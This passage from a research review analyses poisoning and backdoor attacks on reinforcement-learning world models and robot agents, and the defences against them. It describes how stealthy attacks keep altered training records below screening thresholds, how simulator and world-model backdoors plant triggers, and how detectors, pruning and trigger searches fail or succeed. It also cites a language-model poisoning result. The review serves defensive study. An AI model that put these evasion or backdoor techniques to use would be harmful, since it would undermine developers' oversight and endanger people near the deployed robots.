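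| Agent | Result with the shared model | Result when the agent adjusted only its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Nearly the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes | Worse than leaving the poisoned policy unchanged |
| Model-based | Much higher than either alternative at every length tested | Better than leaving the policy unchanged, but well below the shared model |

The paper gives no exact average score for the model-based agent. The model-free results show that repair can do harm if the new model is inaccurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model-free agent's recovery method is more sensitive to such errors.

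Repair depends on knowledge gathered beforehand. Xu and colleagues assume that the server and its communication with the agents are secure, although they acknowledge that a malicious participant could poison the shared model. Their method also needs several related systems, so an isolated agent can't use it.

They also assume that the attacker changes only the settings, not the underlying laws. A shorter pole affects every movement, so a few episodes reveal a lot about its length. At the depot, by contrast, the repair would work only if the same setting affected both routes or if the learner drove B during diagnosis.

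### Who checks the trusted source

A secure server, an independent table and a clean model used to screen training data all need a trustworthy source of their own. If that source is another model, that model needs one too. At some point, someone has to measure the real environment, which at the depot means driving route B.

The supplier may be able to do this with fewer lost deliveries than the learners. If 1,000 learners each ran the 35-run test on the same clean table, they would lose 3,500 deliveries in total, while a single test by the supplier would lose 3.5. But centralising the test also concentrates the risk, and Liu and colleagues warn that a compromised update can affect an entire fleet.

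The Coalition for Secure AI describes what signing requires only in general terms, such as the work of integrating it and the time needed to verify large models. It gives no labour costs. An independent world model would require a second training run, and separate data so that the same poison doesn't reach both models. Xu and colleagues argue that their repair method needs little from the individual agent, but someone still has to run the server and connect the other systems.

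Restricting purchases to trusted suppliers keeps out some attackers, but it may also exclude a new supplier whose independent table would have exposed the error on route B. Companies can set their systems to reject models from anyone they don't already trust, and the Coalition expects producers with better security to gain market share.

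## Whether screening holds against an attacker who expects it

The four views first disagree about whether a developer can find poisoned recordings by checking them against a good model. The check can work only if false records conflict with what the model has already learned about the world. A pessimist would reply that the attacker can run the same check and keep every false record close enough to the model's predictions for the developer to accept it. Hu and colleagues designed their attack on fine-tuning data to do this. They then tried three defences: screening the recordings before training, discarding suspicious ones during training, and monitoring the model after deployment.

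### How the attack keeps false records ordinary

The main victim is TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model. It compresses each observation into a latent state, a list of 512 numbers, and predicts how that list will change. At each step it compares 512 three-step action sequences. Hu and colleagues took models pretrained on a million clean transitions and fine-tuned them on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter at most 500. They used 12 simulated tasks, including making a dog run and pushing an object with a robot arm.

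The attacker first searches for a harmful target model, one that leads the planner to low returns although its predictions stay close to the truth. It then picks the records that disagree most with the target model and changes their next states, so that fine-tuning on them moves the victim's weights towards the target. A penalty keeps the size of each change close to

‖P(s, a) − s'‖,

where P(s, a) is the clean model's prediction and s' is the true next state. This is the clean model's ordinary error on that record. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about concealment relative to harm. On one workstation the search takes one to two hours and the alterations about ten minutes, so an attacker can afford to rehearse.

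A developer screens the data by comparing each recorded next state with a reference model's prediction. On the push task, the error, measured as a fraction of the prediction's size, averaged 0.0799 in clean data and 0.0805 in poisoned data. The attack changed only a tenth of the records, so the error on those records rose by about 0.006 on average, less than a tenth of its usual size. A simpler attack, which moved each next state directly towards states of lower value, raised the average error to 0.0983 and did slightly less damage.

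The false records were probably easier to detect on some other tasks. On the simulated cheetah-run task, the average error rose from 0.028 to 0.034. If the altered tenth of the records accounts for the whole increase, its error roughly tripled. This estimate is rough because the averages vary between runs, but it suggests that a screen might work better there than on the push task.

### Screening the recordings before training

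Hu and colleagues tested a version of CUSUM, the running-total test for a change. It adds up the amount by which each prediction error exceeds a baseline, which is the median error in clean data plus an allowance. A trajectory's score is the highest total it reaches. This version doesn't compare two known probabilities, as standard CUSUM does, because the defender doesn't know what the poison looks like.

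The researchers summarise the scores by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They also set an alarm threshold to target false alarms on 5% of clean trajectories.

| Task | Weight on concealment (α) | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
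|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Against the careless attack on the push task, the detector flagged 20 of the 50 poisoned trajectories and missed 30. A developer who has to accept or reject the whole batch would still have good reason to reject it, because clean data produced only three alarms. Against the stealthy attack, the developer would see four alarms instead of three and have no reason to reject the batch.

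These tests are small. With 50 trajectories of each kind, chance can move the AUC by about 0.11 either way, so the true figure for the stealthy push attack could be as high as 0.62. With ten of each kind, the margin is about 0.26, so the humanoid result doesn't rule out a moderately useful detector. Ten clean trajectories are also too few to measure a 5% false-alarm rate, since a single false alarm makes the rate 10%.

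CUSUM may also work poorly against this attack. It works best when errors rise and stay high, but a 100-step trajectory on the push task contains about ten altered records on average. If these are scattered, the score can fall back between them. Hu and colleagues plotted the latent states of the 500 altered humanoid records in two dimensions and found that they largely overlapped with the true ones. They acknowledge that a difference could still exist in the other 510 dimensions.

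### Discarding records with high errors

TRIM, the second defence, ranks the records by how much they disagree with the reference model, discards those that disagree most and trains on the rest. It doesn't classify records as true or false. It repeats the ranking and discarding as training continues, and Hu and colleagues discarded 20% each time.

On humanoid-walk, the clean agent earned a return of about 866. Fine-tuning on poisoned data lowered this to 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Standard deviations across episodes were above 300, so the size of the difference is uncertain. These runs put less weight on concealment than the main experiment on the same task, where the return fell only from 868 to 775. A cruder form of poisoning, which copied the target model's predictions into the records, also did more damage with TRIM, lowering the return to 599 instead of 727.

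The researchers conjecture that the altered records cause TRIM to remove genuine ones. This is plausible, because the attacker keeps the errors of altered records ordinary, while some genuine records have large errors. But a higher share of altered records can't explain much of the damage. Even if all 1,000 discarded records were genuine, the altered share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. In a separate test without TRIM, doubling the share to 20% lowered the return to 317, still well above 183.

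Which genuine records TRIM removes may matter more than how many. A large error often means that the old model predicts a situation badly, and fine-tuning is supposed to teach it about those situations. Removing these records could leave the model with little evidence against the false ones. A researcher could test this by removing the same genuine records from a clean data set and measuring the return.

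### Monitoring the deployed model

Once the agent is acting, a monitor can compare each prediction with the state that follows. Hu and colleagues measured the prediction error over about 5,000 steps in each of ten runs. The table shows six of their tasks. "Random changes" is a version of the attack that aims for random errors instead of a harmful target model, and "model overwritten" means the attacker replaces the deployed network directly with the target model.

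| Task | Return, clean | Return, random changes | Return, stealthy attack | Return, model overwritten | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 | 0.092 | 0.110 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 | 0.080 | 0.171 |
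| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 | 0.019 | 0.068 |

The error rose on all 12 tasks, by as little as 9% on one and to more than three times its clean level on lift-cube. Hu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. On dog-run, the average error varied by only about 0.001 between runs, so an increase of 0.012 stands out. Off-path poisoning of a table, by contrast, doesn't show up in what the learner observes while it follows its plan.

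A higher error doesn't prove poisoning, though. The clean figures come from the model before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning might also change its error. A clumsy agent may reach states that any model would predict badly, such as lying on its back. On the push task, the random changes raised the error to 0.176, slightly more than the deliberate attack did. A higher error would still justify an inspection, but the developer couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong.

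The warning also comes late. On dog-run, 5,000 steps are ten full episodes, and the agent performs badly throughout, which is why Hu and colleagues regard monitoring as a last resort. A shorter test might be enough when the error doubles, but the agent still has to act before the monitor has any data to compare.

A developer could act earlier by testing the old and updated models on trusted recordings and rejecting any update that makes predictions worse. This would probably catch some attacks, but a model that predicts well can still lead to poor control. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier CartPole experiment in which researchers altered the last layer of a dynamics model. The agent became much worse at controlling the pole, although the model fitted the validation data at least as well as before. The researchers edited the weights directly,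 so the result doesn't show that an attacker who can alter only recordings could do the same.

The harm from a given error also depends on the planner. In another test on humanoid-walk, agents compared 1,024 action sequences at each step. Poisoning lowered their return from 875 to 656 when they planned three steps ahead, and from 812 to 87 when they planned six steps ahead. Errors have more time to accumulate in a longer plan, as in the simulation lemma. A limit on prediction error that protects one planner may therefore not protect another that uses the same model.

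### What concealment costs the attacker

The stealthy attack reduced returns by 4% to 25% across the 12 tasks, with a median of about 11%. It worked best on dog-run, where the return fell from 637 to 478. On cheetah-run, the return fell only from 838 to 806, a loss a developer might well tolerate.

Overwriting the model did more damage than altering recordings on 11 of the 12 tasks, and usually far more. On cheetah-run, overwriting reduced the return to 389. An attacker who can only alter recordings has to rely on the victim's own training to produce the target model, and that training moves the model only partway toward the target. In one test on humanoid-walk, the clean model's predictions differed from the target's by 0.15. After fine-tuning, the difference was still 0.11, even though the attacker had altered 30% of the records and put little weight on concealment.

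On two tasks, push and stack-cube, the random changes lowered the return more than the designed attack did. Hu and colleagues chose their main settings to favour concealment and didn't search for the strongest attack on each task, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage. Their other results show that relaxing concealment often increases the damage, sometimes with little change in the error a screen would measure.

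The developer can also dilute the poison with genuine data. On humanoid-walk, the average return was 521 with 500 altered records among 5,000, and 679 with the same 500 among 25,000. That was still below the 739 reached with 250 altered records among 5,000, even though the altered share was 2% rather than 5%. The averages are noisy, but they suggest that the number of altered records matters as well as their share, so a developer who estimates only the share could underestimate the risk.

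Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports language-model experiments in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. A model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 16% when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the poisoned examples. The clean examples lacked that instruction, so the contrast taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with it. The effect requires such a marker, which Hu and colleagues' attack doesn't use. Still, a developer can't always judge a batch of data without considering what else the model will learn from.

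### Screens the attacker has not yet faced

In these tests, the attacker had more information than the defender. The attacker penalised each false record using the error of the original pretrained model, which the defender also used for screening. None of the detectors had been trained on examples of the attack.

Screening with a more accurate second model could change the result. The penalty keeps a false record about as far from the truth as the first model's ordinary error. If the second model's error were a fifth as large, a false record would show an error about five times that model's normal level. Screening can take hours, so the second model could be a precise simulator that is too slow for planning. This would work less well where noisy sensors limit the accuracy of every model, and the developer would have to be sure that nobody had poisoned the second model too.

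An even simpler check works when the developer stores the recordings in order. Each intermediate state appears twice, first as the next state of one record and then as the current state of the following one. The basic attack changes only the first copy, so comparing the two copies exposes the attack without statistics. Hu and colleagues anticipated this and built a version that changes both copies. With 5% of the transitions altered, it lowered the return on humanoid-walk to 784.

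That version is probably easier to detect by other means. The average error in its data was 0.102, compared with about 0.090 in clean data for the same task. If only the altered records and those immediately after them account for the increase, their errors more than doubled. Both averages vary between runs, so this needs a direct test. Still, a check that takes almost no work may force the attacker to leave more evidence.

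The attacker also knew the victim's architecture, starting weights and training method. In a preliminary test of an attack without this knowledge, the researchers prepared false records using a model trained on the soccer task, then gave them to a larger model that performs many tasks. This time they altered raw observations instead of latent states. The average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push, although results varied greatly. They used α = 0.1, the careless setting at which the detector had caught 20 of 50 trajectories in the main push experiment. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker without the victim's weights can do this much harm and stay hidden.

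Nearly all the evidence comes from TD-MPC2. The only other type of agent in the study, DINO-WM, plans from camera images. Altering 15% of its fine-tuning records reduced its success rate on an object-pushing task from 92% to 77% and raised its prediction error from 0.11 to 0.16. Hu and colleagues left larger models to future work and tried only to lower returns, not to steer the agent towards a chosen behaviour.

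### Later work on poisoned world models

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack can corrupt a model's adaptation and worsen control in simulation. They don't conclude that a deployed agent would go on poisoning itself with its own later experience. Their survey also covers attacks on state estimators, programs that infer a system's condition from its sensors. In one study, researchers trained an attacker to increase the estimation error while keeping the detector's error signal low. A state estimator is a different kind of system, but it has the same weakness, since an attacker who knows which quantity the defender watches can try to keep that quantity normal.

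The closest evidence on detectors tuned to a particular attack concerns backdoors with triggers. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) built a detector that perfectly separated inputs with the trigger from those without it, with an AUC of 1.00. After they redesigned the attack to evade the detector, its AUC fell to 0.49. A detector that scores highly against one version of an attack can therefore fail once the attacker adapts. This detector relied on a particular feature of the first attack, so the result doesn't show that every tuned detector would fail.

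Checking recordings individually may also miss the poison. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attackers add malicious prompts or altered dynamics to recordings of visibly safe behaviour. The harm appears only after a world model uses those recordings to produce training data for a robot, so a reviewer who watches the original recordings for dangerous movements would find none.

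The survey by Wang and colleagues describes another example, in which the attacker inserts a rider into the opening of a video but leaves the later frames unchanged. This false pairing of opening and later frames teaches the model to predict a future without the rider. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whole sequences because poison may be hidden in the transitions between states.

Recent defences don't necessarily address poisoning. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) train the part of a world model that interprets observations to resist small changes to an image. They found that this significantly improved robustness in four families of world model. But their attacker alters the images given to a model after training, whereas a poisoned recording corrupts the training data, so the model can learn the wrong consequence of an action even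 if it interprets every image correctly.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would let both sides adapt. Researchers would first train a detector on many examples of Hu and colleagues' attack and set its threshold so that it rejects, say, 5% of clean batches. They would then give the detector to the attacker, who would prepare new poisoned data to evade it. The two sides could repeat this several times, with the final measurement made on data that neither had used.

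The test would need far more data than existing tests. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points takes about 450 clean batches. Some of these should come from robots with worn parts or in unfamiliar surroundings, because a useful detector shouldn't flag clean data just for being unusual. The recordings should be in time order and contain raw observations, so that the attacker has to get past the simple checks too. The test should also compare the poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data, to separate the effects of poisoning from those of fine-tuning.

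The most useful result would be the largest loss of return the attacker can cause at each detection rate. If the attacker could still cut dog-run's return by a quarter while the detector rejected poisoned batches no more often than clean ones, screening would have failed on that task. Screening would still be worth having if the only attacks that escaped it reduced return by one or two per cent. Repeating the test with a private reference model would show how much of the attacker's success depends on knowing exactly what the developer will check.

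## Whether a backdoor can be found before its trigger appears

Hu and colleagues' attack lowers returns whenever the agent runs, so a developer can measure the drop. An agent with a backdoor, however, performs well until the attacker shows it the trigger, which may be an object in front of a camera or a series of moves by an opponent. A developer could search for the trigger in advance, but the attacker may be able to choose from far more triggers than anyone could try.

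### A simulator that makes ignoring the trigger costly

Rathbun and colleagues plant a backdoor called Daze without seeing or changing the learner's rewards. Suppose the depot simulator occasionally shows a yellow sign, and the attacker wants the learner to respond by taking route C, a road that ends in a river. If the learner takes C when it sees the sign, the simulation continues as if the sign had never appeared. If it does anything else, its next few deliveries go badly, so it learns to take C whenever it sees the sign. The real depot has no such sign until the attacker puts one up, at which point the learner takes C and drives into the river.

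Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of the best policy for the victim's task, which is true of most tasks worth training for. They then prove two theorems:

1. Any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears.
2. Any such policy is also optimal in the clean task.

The second theorem follows almost directly from the first. A learner that always obeys the trigger never receives the penalty, so the poisoned simulator works like the clean one for that learner. To be optimal, the learner must still do the original task as well as possible.

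If the clean task has only one best policy, and a clean learner and a backdoored learner both find it, they will behave identically whenever the trigger is absent, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. But trained agents seldom reach the exact optimum, so only experiments can show whether real backdoored agents behave normally without the trigger.

In three simulated MuJoCo robot tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The agents then took the attacker's action in 92.4% of triggered states on HalfCheetah, 94.1% on Hopper and 98.5% on Reacher. An action counted as the attacker's if every component was within 0.2 of the attacker's value. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents scored 1,628 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,736 for unpoisoned agents, a gap of about one standard deviation. On the other two tasks, the backdoored agents scored higher than unpoisoned ones by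 less than one standard deviation.

The trigger in these tasks was an extra number added to the state, which a learner could hardly miss. In two other tasks, the input included depth-camera images and the trigger was a plus-shaped object. One task required a wheeled robot to let another robot pass before crossing an intersection, and the other required a robot to carry a ball on a plate to a table. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 92% and 93% of triggered states, and returns without the trigger fell by 5% and 11%.

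Rathbun and colleagues then ran these policies on physical robots, with a piece of foam hung from the ceiling as the trigger. The first robot drove into the other one, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The hardware evidence consists of recorded speeds and videos, which show that the backdoor can transfer to a real robot but not how reliably.

### What carries over to planners

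These experiments attacked model-free learners, which learned by trial and error in the supplied simulator without planning ahead. But the theorems concern the best policy in that simulator, however it is found, so a planner that solved the simulator exactly would also obey the trigger. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might not, if the losses from ignoring the trigger come later.

This backdoor would be hard to hide in a transition table, because the trigger needs its own states. Anyone who read the table would find "depot with yellow sign" next to "depot" and could ask why it was there. A simulator or neural network has no list of states to check in this way.

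A victim that trains in a poisoned simulator has one advantage, because the trigger appears in its training data. The MuJoCo agents trained for 2 million steps, and about 1% of the states they saw, or 20,000, contained the trigger. On Hopper, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when the trigger appeared in only 0.25% of steps, or about 5,000 states. A developer who kept the training states could show them to the finished agent and look for groups in which it always takes the same odd action.

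Rathbun and colleagues also propose looking for correlations between triggers and actions, but they expect that keeping false alarms low will be hard. Developers add strange images and random movements to simulators to prepare robots for the real world, and an attacker can hide the trigger among them. As an immediate precaution, they recommend using simulators whose code the user can inspect.

### Backdoors in downloaded world models

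A developer who downloads a trained world model has no training records to search. Riaño and colleagues study an attacker who controls only the downloaded model. The victim supplies the goals, rewards, clean data and controller, and does not see the trigger before deployment. When the trigger appears, the model's false predictions make the attacker's action look better than the alternatives, so the victim's planner chooses it.

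The experiments included two kinds of victim. One uses LeWorldModel, a world model with a planner that compares predicted action sequences at each step. The other uses DreamerV3 and trains a new policy on the world model's predictions. The table gives success rates for the planner and returns for the trained policy.

| Task | Controller | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present |
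|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Planner | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom | Planner | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT | Planner | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Cube | Planner | 72% | 67% | 25% |
| Walker walk | Trained policy | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah run | Trained policy | 874 | 861 | 1 |
| Quadruped walk | Trained policy | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Walker run | Trained policy | 491 | 445 | 40 |

The trigger had almost no effect on policies trained with clean models of the walker and cheetah, so the unfamiliar image alone doesn't explain the failures. In the Walker run test, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim trained its policy to run. The trigger no longer made every joint move as intended, but the robot still failed.

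The backdoor wasn't always well hidden. On Quadruped walk, the clean return fell by a quarter, which a developer with a reference score would notice. Riaño and colleagues also compared four poisoned DreamerV3 models with seven clean ones on how accurately they reconstructed and predicted clean images. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range. With so few models, the true share of poisoned models that would pass this check could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The developer would also need several independently trained clean models, and most developers download a model to avoid training one.

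In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who trains a complete agent, then alters only its world model before releasing it. The trigger is a magenta sphere in the simulated scene. They attacked TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and the Dreamer variant R2-Dreamer on up to eight tasks from four benchmarks. They measured the average distance between the agent's action and the one the attacker wanted, where 0 is an exact match.

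Unpoisoned agents had distances between 0.75 and 1.19. With the sphere in view, the distance fell to between 0.03 and 0.32 for the two Dreamer agents and between 0.09 and 0.42 for TD-MPC2. The poisoned agents' clean returns were at least 98.8% of the unpoisoned agents' returns. On one task, at most 0.05% of the agent's ordinary decisions came close to the attacker's action, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the backdoor by watching the agent work.

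The sphere was visible for only about 16% of each episode, but it reduced the Dreamer agents' performance by 45% to 90%, depending on the benchmark, because they often kept following the attacker's action after the sphere had gone. TD-MPC2 plans from a short run of recent observations and largely recovered once the sphere left that window, losing between 6% and 45% of its performance. When the sphere stayed in view for the whole episode, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8% of its return on one task. Huang and colleagues evaluated each condition over ten episodes, so these figures are rough estimates.

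In Riaño and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, normal behaviour returned as soon as the trigger disappeared, even with DreamerV3. Huang and colleagues trained their backdoor to persist, and suggest that the Dreamer agents' memory keeps it active. If so, clearing that memory after an alarm should shorten the attack.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer who can't find the trigger might still try to remove the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues tested several repairs that use only clean data, on one task for each kind of controller. Some prune the network by switching off units that the repair method flags as suspect.

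| Repair | Reacher planner, no trigger | Reacher planner, trigger | Walker policy, no trigger | Walker policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 11% | 961 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 81% | 8% | 946 | 24 |
| Pruning the 10% least active units, then fine-tuning | 82% | 7% | 947 | 42 |
| Pruning the 20% most sensitive units | 77% | 5% | 920 | 22 |
| Pruning the 80% most sensitive units | 32% | 16% | 197 | 6 |
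| Retraining to imitate a briefly fine-tuned copy | 67% | 5% | 953 | 42 |

None of these repairs restored normal performance when the trigger was present, though some weakened the attacker's control. On Reacher, the share of triggered steps in which the planner's action closely matched the attacker's fell from 95% to 39% after fine-tuning. But the planner still failed at its task, so the attacker could use the trigger to disable the robot, even if not to steer it precisely.

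Much stronger fine-tuning did remove the effect on the walker. The policy's return was then about 650 to 670 with or without the trigger, roughly 30% below its clean return before fine-tuning. With little clean data, the same fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of the policy's performance.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar form of pruning and two other methods on one DreamerV3 task, where the trigger reduced the return by 50%:

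- Pruning 5% of the network's features and retraining reduced this loss to 31%, at a cost of about 1% of the clean return. Pruning 15% reduced the loss only slightly further, to 28%, and cost 6%. The agent still took the attacker's action while the trigger was visible, but recovered better afterwards.
- SHINE, which looks for the features behind suspicious decisions and retrains the agent to rely on them less, cost a third of the clean return and left the attack intact.
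- Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then filter it out, changed almost nothing.

According to Riaño and colleagues, the failures occur because clean data never activates the part of the model that the trigger uses. But these tests cover only three tasks, and the strong fine-tuning result suggests that a developer with plenty of clean data might find a better compromise.

### Filtering observations and removing suspect neurons

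Two earlier defences protect an ordinary trained policy. State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses clean observations to identify a "safe subspace" of normal variation. It projects each new observation onto that subspace before passing it to the policy, which removes any part of the trigger outside the subspace. BIRD identifies neurons that respond to the backdoor and fine-tunes the policy to remove their influence.

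*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, which searches for triggers and replaces the agent's action when one appears. The triggers were small visual patches in two Atari games. Without a trigger, the undefended agents scored 1.00 on Pong and 22.9 on Breakout.

| Defence | Needs the agent's weights | Needs clean data | Reported cost | Pong score with trigger | Breakout score with trigger |
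|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.03 | 16.3 |
| State sanitisation | No | Yes | 12,000 clean steps | 0.97 | 21.5 |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | About 30,000 to 50,000 steps | 0.96 | 19.9 |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No, but needs a simulator | 600 to 1,000 simulated steps for each corrected action | 0.95 | 20.5 |

State sanitisation, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse all recovered most of the lost performance. When there was no trigger, the first two slightly lowered scores, whereas Plan2Cleanse left the agent unchanged. For each of the two older defences, state sanitisation and BIRD, Chen and colleagues report the same average and standard deviation with and without the trigger. Either these defences cancelled the trigger's effect completely or the two sets of figures come from the same measurement.

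Rathbun and colleagues argue that neither state sanitisation nor BIRD would stop an attack like Daze. They cite 2025 work by three of them, which they say showed that an attacker can easily defeat both defences with evasive triggers. This is plausible for state sanitisation, since a trigger that resembles normal variation would survive the projection. But they don't report testing either defence against Daze. Chen and colleagues' results don't refute the argument, because an ordinary visual patch isn't designed to evade a particular defence.

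Rathbun and colleagues also object that both defences need clean data, which a user can't get from a poisoned simulator. This objection is weaker if the user has a real robot. A robot that records ten observations a second would collect 12,000 in 20 minutes, although a more varied task than Pong might need many more. The user would also have to be sure that the trigger wasn't present during the recording.

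### Searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. Chen and colleagues mainly study triggers that consist of a sequence of moves by another agent, such as an opponent in a race. The defender takes the opponent's role and looks for the moves that make the suspect agent do as badly as possible. In symbols, the defender maximises the expected value of

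−(r₁ + g · r₂ + g² · r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the suspect agent's rewards and g is the discount factor.

The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that have worked best so far. At each point it tries either a random move or one close to the most damaging move it has found. It then replays promising sequences to confirm that they reliably cause a failure. The defender must be able to query the agent and simulate the environment, but doesn't need the agent's weights.

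Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table gives the average share of searches that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile network and are grouped by how often the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
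|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, responds almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, responds moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The searches found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. On the humanoid race, Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. The ant race is a weak test because random moves found a trigger in more than half the searches.

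Acting on the result takes more computation. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates alternative actions and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Each corrected action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the two races. In the mobile network it takes 50 steps, or about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that application. In the humanoid race, Plan2Cleanse raised the agent's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. An agent without a backdoor won only 47%, so some of the gain probably came from the extra planning. In the ant race, the win rate was higher with PolicyCleanse (40%) than with Plan2Cleanse (31%).

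The search also depends on an unpoisoned simulator. In Daze, an agent that obeys the trigger loses no reward in the poisoned simulator, so a search for falling rewards there would find nothing, and replanning would favour the harmful action. The same applies if the defender relies on rewards predicted by a backdoored world model. The defender needs a separate simulator or tests in the real environment.

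Searching a world model for visual triggers seems even harder. Riaño and colleagues adapted DECREE, a scanner that searches for a small image change that makes the model encode many different scenes similarly. When they gave the scanner the internal state the attacker had chosen, poisoned models scored 0.51 to 0.89 and clean ones 0.03 to 0.20, so the two groups could be separated. A real defender wouldn't know that state. Without it, poisoned models scored 0.66 to 0.95 on a different measure and clean ones 0.28 to 0.95, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

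### What a search can and cannot establish

A search can give strong evidence of a backdoor if it finds a trigger that repeatedly causes the same failure in a trustworthy simulator and has little effect on a comparable clean agent. Without the comparison to a clean agent, the defender may have found only an ordinary weakness, such as an opponent's move that would cause any agent to fail. Even after confirming one trigger, the defender can't rule out a second.

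A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a downloaded agent has a backdoor, and the search finds 73.5% of the backdoors whose triggers it covers, with no false alarms. If it covers every plausible kind of trigger, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3%. If half of the plausible backdoors use a kind of trigger it doesn't cover, the chance falls only to about 6.6%, and if it covers none of the plausible triggers, the chance stays at 10%.

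Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating the search from different random starting points. This helps if the misses are due to chance, but less if only the complete trigger has any effect. Tree search works well when part of a trigger does some of the damage, because the search can build on that partial success. If a backdoor responds only to one exact combination of 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion combinations to search and no partial successes to build on.

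An attacker who needs the trigger to work in the real world may not be able to make it that exact. A camera sees an object from different distances and angles and in changing light, so the backdoor has to respond to many slightly different images. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a sphere placed 2 centimetres from its trained position still reduced the success rate by 67% to 100%. Riaño and colleagues found that a very faint trigger still controlled the planner, but the average success rate without the trigger fell to 45%, with large differences between training runs. A trigger that works reliably without harming ordinary performance may therefore be easier to find than the number of possible images suggests.

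A convincing test of this idea would define a class of triggers, such as any object up to a certain size within the camera's view. Attackers who know the search method would choose triggers from that class to evade it, but the triggers would still have to work from different angles. Defenders would then search a mixture of clean and backdoored world models without knowing which were which. Finding every backdoor in 59 poisoned models would give 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than one in 20 backdoors of that kind. A similar number of clean models would be needed to measure false alarms. If attackers could produce reliable triggers that the search kept missing, a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model was safe.
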